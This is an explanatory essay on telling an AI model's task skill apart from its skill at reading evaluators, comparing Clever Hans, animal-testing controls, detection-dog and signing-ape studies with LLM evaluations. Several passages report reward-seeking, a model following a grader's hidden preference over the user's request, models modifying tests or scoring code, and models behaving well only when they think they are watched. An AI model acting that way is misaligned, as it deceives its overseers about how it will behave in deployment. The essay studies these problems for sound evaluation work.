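# Telling skill at reading evaluators apart from skill at the task in AI assessments

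## What does it mean to read the evaluator instead of doing the task?

A test score is good evidence of an ability only if the ability produced the score. Teachers, animal psychologists and people who test artificial intelligence (AI) have all met cases where test-takers instead based their answers on information they picked up from whoever ran the test, or from how they ran it.

Suppose two candidates each get eighteen of twenty questions right on an oral arithmetic exam. One works out the sums. The other cannot add, but counts upward aloud, watches the examiner's face and stops at the number where the examiner relaxes, which is roughly what the horse Clever Hans did in Germany in the early 1900s. Nobody could tell the candidates apart from their scores alone. Adding questions would not help, because watching the face works equally well on every question. Using an examiner who did not know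 the answers would help a great deal, because the candidate who can add would still get about eighteen right, while the other would have to guess.

A test-taker who works out the sums in an arithmetic test is using *task competence*, the ability to produce the right result from the task itself, without help from the evaluator. One who watches the examiner's face for hints is *evaluator-reading*, which means using information about the evaluator or the test, rather than the task, to score well. This can happen without any wish to cheat, and without the evaluator knowing that there is anything to read. Many test-takers presumably do both, so the practical problem is often to work out how much of a score comes from each.

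An exam whose examiner lacks the answers is a *blind test*, meaning that the person or system that could give a cue does not know the answer or the condition. Another way to separate the candidates would be to find an examiner who sincerely believes a few wrong answers. Those questions would be *conflict trials*, items on which the evaluator's cue and the correct response point in different directions. Without some such arrangement the two abilities stay tangled. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, make the same point about AI models: one that pursues its grader's judgement and one that pursues the intended goal behave identically for as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. (A *grader* is whoever or whatever scores an output: a person, a program or another AI model.)

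### What an evaluator can give away

An evaluator can leak the correct answer, what the grader rewards, or the fact that a test is going on at all.

An *answer cue* is something in the questioner's behaviour or the wording of the question that gives away the correct answer. A police officer who runs a line-up and knows which man is the suspect can give one without speaking. The National Research Council's *Identifying the Culprit* (2014) warns that unintended gestures and facial expressions can show a witness where the suspect stands, and recommends blind line-ups for that reason. A language model is a program that has learned from a large amount of text to write replies to a *prompt*, so the cue has to be in the prompt. For example, a user might write "I'm fairly sure it's B, but which option is right?" when the answer is B.

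A *preference cue* shows what a grader rewards, whether or not that is correct. The classic human case is a 1974 study of 30 final-year law students at Edinburgh. Joughin's *The hidden curriculum revisited* (2010) reports that five were "cue-seekers" who went to staff to find out their interests and the likely exam topics, eleven picked up hints without hunting for them, and fourteen were "cue-deaf" and just worked hard. According to Gibbs, in *53 Powerful Ideas All Teachers Should Know About*, the cue-seekers would take a teacher for a beer and try to find out their favourite theorist. They got Firsts, the top class of degree, and the cue-deaf did much less well. But Joughin considers five cue-seekers dangerously few to generalise from, and they may well have been better at law too.

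Højmark and colleagues give an example from an unfinished version of OpenAI's o3 model. The user asked for an odd number, but metadata in the prompt showed that the grader rewarded even ones, and the model followed the grader's criterion instead of the request. The researchers picked the example by hand, so it shows that this happens but not how often.

A *test cue* shows that the situation is a test and not ordinary use. Staff in a Brazilian intensive-care unit cleaned their hands at 64.7% of opportunities with a human observer in the room and at 40.3% with only an electronic system recording, as Casaroto, Generoso and colleagues found in *Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance* (2022). The observers wore uniform and, if anyone asked, said they were looking for problems in the unit. So staff may have reacted to being watched without ever learning what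 the observers were counting. (The comparison is not perfectly clean: the observers came for up to 15 minutes a day, while the sensors ran around the clock.)

*SCARCE* (2026) studied AI agents, models that act over many steps, working together on code. One agent had to bid for working time after its deadline had passed. In its private reasoning, it wrote that the scenario "seems designed to check" whether it would invent a bid, and it honestly bid zero. An agent that simply cared about honesty would also have bid zero.

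*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested, whether or not it says so. *Grader awareness* is an internal representation that something will grade the output, or of how it will be graded. A model can know that it is being tested without knowing what passes the test. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, OpenAI, 2026) describes how a model can correctly conclude that it is in a test of its willingness to refuse dangerous instructions, then wrongly conclude that the test rewards following them. The paper's term *metagaming* comes from tabletop games, where a player uses knowledge from outside the story to choose a move. In AI, it means reasoning about scoring or oversight that lies outside the scenario in the prompt, whether or not that reasoning is correct.

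### How AI tests produce a score

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that a language model learns from examples rather than from rules written by hand, and that when it makes a mistake in training, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections inside it, called *weights*. When the trained model runs, a prompt passes through its layers as patterns of numbers called *activations*. Researchers can inspect activations and can also change them mid-run to strengthen or weaken a concept. They call this *steering*.

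Besides the question, a prompt can include instructions, a required format, earlier conversation, files and stray metadata. A text-only model cannot see an examiner's face, but it receives all of this. Test prompts also have a recognisable style. *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) contrasts the tidy prompts of evaluations, which ask for visible reasoning and strict formatting, with the terse requests of ordinary users who want a single number or a code fix.

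A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. The simplest rule compares the output with a stored answer, as in MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice questions on subjects from school biology to professional law. For code, a program can run the model's solution against tests the model has not seen. Essays, advice and conversation have no stored answer, so people rate them, or an *LLM judge* (a language model acting as the grader) does. According to *Operationalising Multi-Dimensional Evaluation for Conversational Agents* (2026), human raters are good at judging coherence and helpfulness, but they are slow and expensive and they disagree with each other, so many developers have the LLM judge do most of the rating and people audit a sample.

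What a model can gain by reading the evaluator depends on the scoring method. When responses are checked against a stored answer, flattery doesn't help, but the wording around the question can still give the answer away. Human raters and LLM judges have preferences that a model can appeal to. Agents that can run code may even have access to the scoring system, and NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, cites cases in which models raised their scores by modifying the tests or the scoring code. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) objects to the common practice of treating these graders as interchangeable measures of success, because success has separate parts: whether the agent handled the task, whether it respected the policy it was under, and whether it made the right decision about committing to an action. One grader may track some of these parts much better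 than others.

Graders also shape models during training. In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the training algorithm makes the behaviour behind high scores more likely. The algorithm uses only the score, so if a grader gives full marks to both a correct proof and a wrong one that looks correct, training makes both kinds of proof more likely. This is why Højmark and colleagues worry about *reward-seeking*, which they define as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. A reward-seeker that predicts its grader well gets the same high scores as a model that does what its developers want, so training cannot penalise it.

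Many recent models write out intermediate steps before they answer. This written *chain of thought* is the most direct evidence researchers have of evaluator-reading. For example, one agent in *SCARCE* wrote, "Let me think about what the grader expects here." But Højmark and colleagues caution that a model can act on its beliefs about a grader without writing them down, and that written reasoning often doesn't clearly match the action that follows. A chain of thought that mentions no grader is therefore weak evidence that the model ignored one.

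### Memorised answers, data shortcuts and biased graders

Test designers call the attribute they want to measure a *construct*. Reading the evaluator is a case of what the psychologist Samuel Messick called "construct-irrelevant easiness", where something other than the construct makes items easier for some candidates. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies the term to people who copy an AI's answers. Repeating the test does not expose the problem. The face-watcher in the arithmetic exam might score eighteen every week, and that score would be reliable without measuring arithmetic.

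Evaluator-reading is one of several sources of such easiness. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, the write-up of a 2025 keynote lecture, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell lists others, including contamination, where the benchmark's questions were in the model's training data, and "approximate retrieval", where the model pieces an answer together from similar questions it has met. In both cases the model relies on memory and needs no information from the examiner. The standard check is to reword the question. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) had another model rewrite each of 100 MMLU questions twice, once in entirely different words and once with the key people or things described indirectly instead of named. The required knowledge stayed the same, so a model that has it should keep its score, while one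 that recalls the wording should lose some of it. The indirect version arguably adds a step of inference, so a drop there is weaker evidence of memorisation than a drop on the plain paraphrase. An examiner's hint could survive rewording, and using a blind examiner would not address memorised answers.

Exploiting statistical shortcuts in the data is also different from reading the evaluator. Højmark and colleagues cite a game-playing program that learned to run to the right through each level instead of collecting the coin that earned its reward, and a pneumonia detector that learned to recognise which hospital had taken an X-ray. Both gave right outputs for wrong reasons, but neither picked up anything about what an evaluator knew or wanted. The patterns were in the levels and the images, and would have been there if nobody had been testing. The literature uses overlapping terms for the two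 problems. In *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025) describe "Clever Hans moments" in AI, such as image classifiers that rely on textures and fail when someone alters a picture imperceptibly. The comparison is fair as a warning against crediting a system with too much, but the classifiers have no questioner to read, and the remedy is to change the data rather than the examiner.

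The evaluator's own scoring can also be biased. LLM judges tend to favour longer answers, answers in a particular position and their own output. A model that usually writes long answers will benefit from the length bias even if it has no information about the judge, and its extra score is then due entirely to the judge's bias. The model is reading the evaluator only if it writes long answers *because* the judge favours them. We can distinguish the two cases by asking what the model would do if it believed the judge favoured short answers.

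### Where the borders blur

That last test gives an awkward answer for habits. Suppose a model has trained for a long time against a judge that prefers long answers, and now writes long answers for everyone. The model has learned the judge's preference, but it no longer uses any information about a judge, and a new belief about judges would not change what it writes. Højmark and colleagues would not call this reward-seeking, because they reserve the term for models that represent the grader and are guided by beliefs about it. Someone who looked only at the scores could not tell this habit from reward-seeking.

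A model that recognises a question from a famous benchmark may recall the answer, and may also infer that someone is testing it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) therefore has its grader record separately whether the model thinks the question comes from a test-like source and whether it thinks the user is testing it. This separation seems right, because a student may paste in an old exam question for help with homework, and an evaluator may write a question that resembles no exam.

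Sometimes the questions themselves help give away the answers. *Technical flaws in multiple-choice questions in the access exam to medical specialties*, a study of the Spanish exam for junior doctors, found pairs of questions about the same image in which one could supply a clue to the other, which helps candidates who are practised at taking tests. This counts as an answer cue because the clue comes from how someone built the test, not from medicine. An agent in *SCARCE* that had to make hidden tests pass used the same kind of cue when it tried to work out where the evaluator had got the answer, reasoning that the tests probably came straight from the code change in the original project.

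A model can know the scoring rule without gaming it. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) deals with prompts that openly state an exploitable metric. Its instructions to the LLM judge count an answer as gaming if it flatters the grader instead of doing the task, or if it is code that only handles the listed test cases. An answer that really does the task is not gaming, even if it satisfies the metric, mentions the metric or is mediocre. This distinction is usable, but it is harder to apply when reading people is part of the task.

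### Why it matters once the test is over

How a system earned its score matters because people test systems to predict how they will do elsewhere. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that performance in tests before release does not reliably predict usefulness or risk afterwards. Much of that gap probably exists because real tasks are messier than benchmark tasks. Reading the evaluator adds to the gap because it makes good performance depend on a person or program that will later be absent, different or wrong.

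The line-up shows what happens when the evaluator is wrong. A witness who reads the officer will pick out the officer's suspect even when the officer has the wrong man, and the court then hears the officer's suspicion presented as independent evidence. Likewise, an AI model that tracks a flawed grader produces answers that look correct to that grader. If the grader's preferences merely differ from the user's, the harm may be small. For example, a model that has learned a grader's preference for long explanations will give them to people who wanted one number.

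A model that was working for approval has nothing left to track when the evaluator is absent. Schoen and Nitishinskaya are concerned with models that behave well because they believe they are being monitored. In their example, a model deployed with sensitive data may infer that the operator keeps fewer logs there and that nobody is likely to check its actions later. Its good behaviour in testing, where it assumed somebody would check, is then a poor guide to what it will do in deployment.

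## How do animal researchers keep their own cues out of a test?

Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with his hoof, but in 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that the horse answered correctly only when he could see someone who knew the answer. His questioners were making small movements, without realising it, that showed him when to stop. Animal researchers have since developed controls against such cues from people. Each control blocks only some cues, so careful studies combine several.

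### What each control stops

The most direct control is to use an experimenter who does not know the answer, so that their posture, gaze or breathing cannot reveal it. In *Did You Ever Hear the One About the Horse that Could Count?*, Beran (2012) describes his first project as a graduate student, in which chimpanzees matched numerals to dots on a computer screen and he handed out the treats. He was told never to look at the screen while an animal was working, so he learned whether it was right when the chimpanzee did, from a tone or buzz played by the computer.

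The person who sets up a test can still leave traces that give away the answer. *Cueing and Probable Cause* (Ensminger and Papet, 2011) discusses an Oregon drug case in which a defence expert suggested that police dogs could pass their certification by following the scent of whoever had hidden the drugs. Another witness replied that the people who hid the drugs wore gloves and also walked to many other spots in the area.

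A screen hides the experimenter's posture, gaze and facial expression, even when the experimenter knows the answer. Harry Harlow's laboratory used one in the 1930s in the Wisconsin General Test Apparatus, which let the experimenter watch a monkey without being seen. But an animal can still hear a person behind a screen, and a dog can smell that person. Testing the animal with no one else in the room removes those cues too, but it has a drawback discussed later in this section.

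Automation goes further, because having a computer present the items and score the responses prevents experimenters from giving away the right answer with their hands or letting their hopes influence what counts as a response. Animals can still use any cues the programmer built into the items. In a 1967 study, for example, chimpanzees chose the picture that matched a sample more than 90% of the time. Later control conditions showed that they had learned 17 separate rules for the particular displays instead of learning to match.

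To rule out memorised answers, researchers can use new items and count only the first presentation of each, before feedback can teach the answer. The number of items also matters. In one experiment, pigeons memorised the answers when there were 24 pictures, but switched to a general matching rule when there were up to 768. However, new items don't prevent an animal from responding to cues the researcher gives during the test.

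Unrewarded probe trials are test items that the experimenter mixes in with ordinary ones and never rewards, whatever the animal does. The animal then can't learn during the test which choice is rewarded, or which twitch by the experimenter goes with a reward. It can still use a twitch it learned beforehand. If the probes are frequent enough to notice, it may also stop trying.

Researchers counterbalance a test by putting the correct option on the left as often as on the right and varying the order of conditions between animals. An animal that always goes left will then do no better than chance. Random placement also keeps people from guessing the answer from a pattern. Fred Helfers, a retired police dog handler who designs certification tests in the American north-west, spends hours rolling dice to decide which suitcases or cars will hold the drugs, according to NPR. But random placement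 doesn't stop a person in the room who knows where the drugs are from cueing the dog.

In blind coding, someone who does not know the condition or the right answer scores a video of the test. This keeps the scorer's hopes from affecting the score. It cannot remove a cue given during filming, though other people can check the recording for one. In a South Dakota case that Ensminger and Papet describe, a handler testified that his dog had signalled aggressively at a car's trunk. A dissenting judge who watched the video saw only a brief nip at the bumper, after the officer had spoken to the dog.

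Using an unfamiliar experimenter removes private signals that have developed between an animal and its trainer. But most people make involuntary movements when they are waiting for a particular answer, so a stranger can still cue the animal. Clever Hans did well with many strangers.

### Why the experimenter's word is not enough

Beran complains that papers often replace a control with an assurance that the experimenter looked straight ahead, did not react and gave the animal no feedback. He argues that nobody can conclude this. The people who cued Hans did so without knowing it, and would have given the same assurance in good faith. An experimenter's sincerity is evidence that they did not cheat, but it cannot rule out cues they did not notice giving.

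Beran concludes that a person who knows the answer should not both ask the question and score the response. One person can prepare the trial without seeing the animal's response, while another scores the response without knowing the correct answer. At the very least, Beran wants some control trials in which cueing is impossible, to see whether the animal performs as well in those as in the others.

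Experimenters can also influence an animal without giving away any answer, as Robert Rosenthal and Kermit Fode showed in *The Effect of Experimenter Bias on the Performance of the Albino Rat* (1963). They gave twelve psychology students five rats each, and told half of the students that their rats came from a "maze-bright" strain and the other half that theirs were "maze-dull". The rats were ordinary and had been labelled at random. Each rat ran a T-shaped maze ten times a day for five days, and the darker arm led to food. The "bright" rats averaged 2.32 correct runs a day and the "dull" ones 1.54, and by the last day the gap had widened to 3.26 against 1.83. The "dull" rats also refused to leave the start in 29% of runs, compared with 11% for the "bright" rats.

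Those refusals suggest that the students mostly affected how willing the rats were to run, and the students with "bright" rats did report handling them more gently. A screen around the maze would not have helped much if the difference came from handling between runs. The students needed to be ignorant of the label as well as of the correct arm. (They also scored their own rats, so some of the gap may be in the scoring.)

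Beran wrote his article after refereeing yet another study in which one person set up the trial, watched the animal and recorded the response. He thinks too many papers like it get through peer review, but he offers no count. *Minimizing Observer Bias in Behavioral Studies* (2012), by Gordon Burghardt and colleagues, found that fewer than one in ten papers in leading animal behaviour journals reported steps such as blind scoring. Some researchers presumably work blind without mentioning it, and many field studies involve no questioner who could give a cue, but a reader of a typical paper from those journals couldn't tell whether the researchers had worked blind. This matters more in animal cognition than in some other fields because, as Beran points out, its studies tend to use few subjects and other laboratories rarely repeat them.

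### What the dogs' false alerts show

A handler's cue to a police dog could send someone to prison. *Handler beliefs affect scent detection dog outcomes* (Lit, Schweitzer and Oberbauer, 2011) tested 18 handlers with certified drug or explosives dogs in a church that none of them had visited before. According to UC Davis (2011), the researchers' university, the handlers were told that each of four rooms might contain up to three target scents, and that red paper would mark the location of a scent in two of the rooms. Both claims were false, because the researchers had hidden no drugs or explosives anywhere. One room had nothing added, one had the red paper, one had hidden sausage and tennis balls to attract the dogs, and one had the paper at the same spot as the sausage and balls.

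Each team searched every room twice. An observer who did not know how the rooms differed recorded each place where the handler said the dog had alerted, meaning it had given its trained signal, such as sitting or barking. The handlers called 225 alerts, all of them wrong. AviationPros reported that only 21 of the 144 searches had no alerts.

The average number of alerts was about the same in all four rooms. This is consistent with the handlers' beliefs causing the alerts, because they expected to find something in every room. In the rooms with red paper, they reported more alerts at the paper than elsewhere, and the paper affected where they called alerts more than the sausage and tennis balls did.

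Dog trainers and handlers denounced the study, and Lit, a former detection-dog handler herself, could not get their cooperation for further work. She later called it "a real career-ender". The most detailed criticism comes from Ensminger and Papet, one of whom ran a company called K9 Resources. They note that at the start of each testing day an experimenter carried real marijuana and gunpowder, in sealed bags, into all four rooms and briefly set the containers down by the door to keep up the deception. Some odour may therefore have lingered in any of the rooms. The researchers answered that no dog had alerted at those doors, and that dogs learn to find the source of a scent rather than scattered traces. Ensminger and Papet reply that many dogs learn to find the source by following scattered traces.

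They are right that this flaw was avoidable, and it may have inflated the total of 225 alerts, but it doesn't explain why the alerts clustered around pieces of red paper.

Their other criticism seems more serious to anyone interested in cueing. The researchers did not film the searches, and the handlers themselves called the alerts. A handler who believed that there was a scent by the paper may have slowed down there and so prompted the dog to sit. Or the handler may have seen an alert when the dog had done nothing much. Beran cites the study as showing that the handlers' beliefs affected what the dogs did, but it shows only that they affected what the handlers *reported*. That difference matters for deciding whether the dogs were reading people, and Lit herself called for a repeat with video.

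For *Effect of Handler Knowledge of the Detection Task on Canine Search Behavior*, DeChant, Ford and Hall (2020) filmed 20 professional dog-and-handler teams and 39 that compete in scent detection as a sport. Each team searched three areas, and only the first two contained a target. Half of the handlers knew that there were exactly two targets and that one area was empty. The others knew only that there were three areas, and nobody received false information.

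Knowing about the empty area made no detectable difference to false alerts there, which 40% of the professional teams and 51% of the sport teams called at least once. But uninformed sport handlers kept their dogs in the empty area for 69 seconds longer than informed ones did, and their dogs looked back at them about three times as often. Eight of the informed sport handlers had already found both targets, so they had strong reason to believe that the third area was empty, but two of them still called an alert there.

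This is weaker evidence against Lit and colleagues than it may appear. In a survey afterwards, informed and uninformed handlers gave similar answers about whether they had expected a target in the last area, so the instructions may not have changed their beliefs much. With only ten professionals in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. These handlers also had no reason to favour one particular spot, whereas the red paper gave Lit's handlers a reason to do so.

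DeChant and colleagues also ran two versions of the same kind of search. A researcher who knew where the target was watched the search in one version and faced a wall in the other, which they call double-blind. Accuracy was similar, so the dogs and handlers were apparently not relying on cues from her. However, she was trained and knew about unintentional cueing, and DeChant and colleagues warn that a judge with a stake in the result might behave differently. Having her face the wall was also closer to putting her behind a screen than to a blind test, because she still knew where the target was.

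### The quarrel over signing apes

From the late 1960s, several American teams taught chimpanzees and other apes to use signs from American Sign Language or symbols on a keyboard, and reported that the animals named things and combined words. Critics soon compared the apes to Clever Hans, because the animals worked face to face with devoted teachers who knew the right answer and often decided what an ambiguous hand movement meant. The semiotician Thomas Sebeok pressed this objection hardest, and in 1980 he and Rosenthal organised a conference on the Clever Hans phenomenon at the New York Academy of Sciences.

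The psychologist Herbert Terrace had made a related criticism of his own project, in which he raised a chimpanzee called Nim to sign. He at first believed that Nim was producing simple sentences. After reviewing the videotapes, he and his colleagues reported in *Can an Ape Create a Sentence?* (1979) that Nim's teachers had often signed just before he did and that many of his signs repeated theirs, which the teachers had not noticed at the time.

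Allen and Beatrix Gardner, who had taught the chimpanzee Washoe to sign, replied that they had tested for cueing all along. *A Vocabulary Test for Chimpanzees* (1984) describes their full procedure, which combined several of the controls above. A chimpanzee looked at a photograph that the person beside it could not see, and that person wrote down the sign it made. A second observer, who could not see the photograph either, recorded the sign independently. Each photograph was new to the chimpanzee, so it could not have memorised the answer. The chimpanzees still named most of the pictures correctly, and the two observers usually agreed on the signs.

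This is a good reply to the charge that the apes could name things only when someone in front of them knew the answer. It doesn't address Terrace's question of whether strings of signs were sentences or partly imitations of the teacher, because a chimpanzee could have a real vocabulary without grammar.

Sue Savage-Rumbaugh and colleagues later tested comprehension instead, in *Language Comprehension in Ape and Child* (1993). They gave a bonobo called Kanzi 660 spoken requests, many of them odd enough that he was unlikely to have heard them before. On the blind trials, the speaker sat behind a one-way mirror, and anyone in the room with Kanzi wore headphones playing loud music. He carried out about 72% of the requests correctly overall and did no worse on the blind trials. Cueing was no longer the point in dispute, but critics can still argue about how much grammar he needed, since many requests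 have only one sensible reading once the listener knows the nouns.

### When isolation hides a real ability

The ape researchers also objected that a social animal left alone with a machine or a stranger may fail because it is frightened, bored or distracted, a problem that extends well beyond apes. The control then removes the animal's motivation along with the cue, so researchers can't tell which loss caused the failure.

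*You Are Not My Handler!* gives some evidence that this happens. Nine detection dogs worked with their usual handler and with a different one. With the second handler, they found fewer of the targets and spent more of their time distracted and less of it sniffing. Three of the nine did not work for the second handler at all. Those three dogs' scores don't show that they had been reading their usual handler, because a dog's score doesn't measure its sense of smell if it isn't sniffing. In *Insights from the field*, a study of what handlers think of testing standards, one handler makes the same point by saying that, unlike a gun, which fires the same for anybody, a dog he passes to a colleague will work but won't give everything.

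The best method is to keep the familiar person in the room but not tell them the answer. If the animal does well when its companion knows the answer and badly when the companion doesn't, loneliness can't explain the difference, because the animal had company both times. In Helfers' certification tests, the dog works with its own handler, but neither the handler nor the test administrator knows where the drugs are.

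Handlers who don't know where the drugs are still have expectations. Helfers' dice rolls sometimes produce several searches in a row with no drugs, and he recalls some new teams failing such a run. He thinks the handlers could not believe there was nothing to find, so they kept circling the car until they saw something that may not have been there. This is a reason to include empty trials, as Ensminger and Papet also recommend, and to tell people that they will occur. A handler who doesn't know the answer may also be more hesitant than one who does, and the dog may notice. So even with this design, a small drop in performance is ambiguous, because hesitation might have caused it, but hesitation is an unlikely explanation for a fall to chance.

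### From animals to language models

A language model can't see an experimenter lean forward, but some animal researchers think that the field's habits transfer anyway. Rane, Kirkman and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose five principles for testing language models:

- Design control conditions with an adversarial attitude, which means looking for every other way in which the subject could have succeeded and then testing for it.
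- Check that performance survives changes in the items.
- Study the pattern of failures and not only the score.
- Keep claims about behaviour apart from claims about the mechanism behind it.
- Meet the subject where it is, so that it does not fail for irrelevant reasons.

The fourth principle comes with a useful term. Adult meerkats give their pups injured prey to practise on, and biologists call this "functional" teaching because it works like teaching whether or not the adult has any idea what the pup knows. The paper suggests describing a model's theory of mind as "functional" in the same sense. The fifth principle is that controls should test the researcher's theory rigorously without being unfair to the animal, which is the isolation problem again.

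The case study in *Position* tested transitive inference, the step from "A is bigger than B" and "B is bigger than C" to "A is bigger than C". Rats, pigeons and even wasps have shown some version of it. GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in 2024, scored 100% on simple questions with three or four letters. It scored 97% with a chain of seven animal names in order of size, and 92% when random strings replaced the names. When the prompt ordered the animals in a way that contradicted their real sizes, accuracy fell to 78%.

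The last experiment copied a standard animal procedure and dropped the words "bigger than". The researchers put seven unrelated words in a hidden order and showed the model neighbouring pairs, one at a time. The model picked a word from each pair and received the feedback "correct" or "incorrect". The higher word was always correct. GPT-4o learned the six pairs within three to five trials each. The researchers then tested it on pairs it had never seen together, such as the second word and the sixth. They left out the words at the two ends because one had always been right and the other always wrong, so a subject could choose correctly from that alone. The model scored 40%, which they treat as roughly chance.

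They conclude that GPT-4o lacks a general ability for transitive inference. That seems too strong, given that it scored 92% on meaningless strings, where knowing about animals could not have helped. The 78% shows that what the model knew about real animals interfered with its reasoning, much as it might with a person's. The 40% is harder to interpret because the feedback didn't indicate that the words formed an order. A model that treated the six pairs as six separate facts would have learned them perfectly and then had to guess. The comparison with pigeons is still fair, since they manage without an explanation too. But telling the model to expect a hidden order would have shown whether it could not make the inference or had not seen that one was wanted.

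## Do AI models take the answer from the way a question is asked?

Clever Hans tapped until his questioner relaxed, so in effect the questioner chose the answer. Someone chatting with a language model can do much the same by asking again until it gives the right answer. People can also put the answer into the question by mentioning what somebody thinks it is or by wording the options so that they reveal it.

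### Asking again until the answer is right

A model that knows nothing about a subject and guesses at four-option questions will get about 25% right. If the user replies "that's wrong, try again" after every mistake, and the model never repeats a rejected option, the user's replies alone will raise its score to 50% after one round, 75% after two and 100% after three.

Kambhampati (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, argued that some claims about AI reasoning rest on the Clever Hans effect. The model guesses, and the person prompting it, who knows which guesses are wrong, steers it towards the answer, perhaps without meaning to. Kambhampati gave the person credit for the answer. This method is of doubtful use to anyone who doesn't already know the answer. He would ask whether a person or a program wrote the follow-up prompts, who decided that the final answer was correct,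 and whether the prompts added knowledge about the problem or only urged the model to try again.

The essay reports no experiment with human prompters. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, replaced the person with a program, which let them vary how much feedback the model got. They gave GPT-4, then a leading model, 100 problems of each of four kinds. In the Game of 24, the task is to combine four numbers using arithmetic to make 24. In graph colouring, it is to colour the points of a network so that no two linked points match. In Blocksworld, it is to stack blocks into a required arrangement, and Mystery Blocksworld is the same puzzle with unrelated words in place of the usual names.

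| Problem | One attempt | GPT-4 checks itself | Program says only "wrong" | Program names the first error | Same prompt repeated, up to 15 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 38% | 28% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 37% | 40% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 87% | 68% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 8% | 9% |

In the last three columns, a program that reliably checked answers determined when to stop. GPT-4 was mostly poor at checking its own work. For instance, it rejected 113 of 118 correct graph colourings and then went on to worse attempts.

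In the last column, GPT-4 got an identical prompt each time, with no record of its earlier attempts, so it had no feedback to read. Its scores still rose because the program discarded wrong answers. The extra attempts helped only when something could recognise a correct answer. Taking the most common of 15 answers, which doesn't require knowing the solution, gave only 6% in the Game of 24 and 14% in graph colouring.

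If a model has a chance *p* of solving a problem on each independent try, its chance of solving it at least once in *k* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. This is 54% when *p* is 5% and *k* is 15. GPT-4's actual figure in the Game of 24 was 28%, presumably because some puzzles were almost impossible for it and others fairly easy.

On Blocksworld, GPT-4 reached 87% when the feedback named its first error, compared with 68% from repeated tries, so it must have made some use of the feedback. Stechly and colleagues say that the amount of feedback made very little difference, which isn't true of this test. However, the feedback contained information about the problem that an unaided model would have lacked.

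When a program does the checking, the score still measures the model and the checker together, which is fair if the checker will also be there in ordinary use. That is realistic for planning, where a program can check a plan without having a solution in advance, but less realistic for multiple-choice questions, where the checker needs the answer key. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) tested the small model LLaMA-8B on GPQA, a set of hard four-option science questions. The model's score rose from 21% to 67% when it was told each time that its answer was wrong, while a majority vote over ten answers reached only 31%. Much of that rise could come from simply eliminating wrong options.

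Kambhampati's further conclusion, that language models do not really plan, is out of date. He based it partly on GPT-4's scores, which collapsed when his group disguised the names in planning problems. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025), Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp gave models 360 new planning problems to solve without tools and used a program to check the plans. GPT-3.5 solved none. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, while the best conventional planning program solved 234. When random strings replaced all the names, Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231. It recognised some of the disguised puzzles from their structure, but in the four types it never recognised, it solved only seven fewer problems in total than with the original names. On Mystery Blocksworld and three other planning sets, Gemini 3 Flash averaged 97% without planning tools, according to *End-to-end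 PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025).

Newer models can also correct themselves on some tasks. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) asked five models to revisit their answers without any outside information. One task was to find true-or-false values that satisfy a list of logical conditions, which is hard to do but easy to check. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved from 76% to 94% on it without changing any right answers to wrong ones. Gains were smaller and less consistent on the other tasks. The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that self-correction often makes results worse, whereas reliable or stronger outside feedback improved every result it lists.

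The models have improved a great deal, but the warning about method still holds, because a user who knows the answer can inflate a strong model's score as easily as a weak one's, at least until the model gets everything right on the first try.

### When somebody suggests an answer

A questioner can also reveal the answer in a single message. To measure this effect, researchers take questions with known answers, add a sentence that favours one option, and count how many of the model's answers change.

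In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, Ravikiran and Vohra (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemma 4 and Qwen3 on 5,000 multiple-choice questions in English and four Indian languages. Each question came in eleven versions. One had no hint, and several included a claim that an expert, a majority, a student or another AI had chosen a particular option. Another added an irrelevant sentence to test whether extra words alone would change the answers. The models had to reply with one letter and no reasoning.

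The models got 49.2% right with no hint and 49.9% with the irrelevant sentence. When the prompt said "A subject expert chose option X", they scored 84.9% if X was right and 30.0% if it was wrong. Hints from a majority had less effect, with scores of 73.8% when the hint was right and 44.6% when it was wrong.

The helpful hint can fool a tester. Someone who unknowingly passed on an expert's correct answers would see a score of 85% and have no reason to suspect that the models score only 49% without hints. The misleading hint is a conflict trial, so it reveals the models' reliance on hints.

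However, a model that picks the suggested wrong option might have picked it anyway. Ravikiran and Vohra therefore look only at questions that a model answered correctly without a hint:

switch rate = (right without the hint, suggested wrong option with it) ÷ (right without the hint, any valid answer with it)

The rate of switching from a right answer to the hinted wrong one was 41.1% when the hint came from an expert and 12.5% when it came from a majority. With the expert hint, the rate ranged from 17% for GPT-5.4 to 66% for Gemma. Some of the switching may be noise, because the researchers did not report how often an irrelevant sentence led models to switch from a right answer to the same wrong one. Noise could explain a rate as small as Claude's 1.3% when the hint came from another AI, but it is unlikely to explain 41%.

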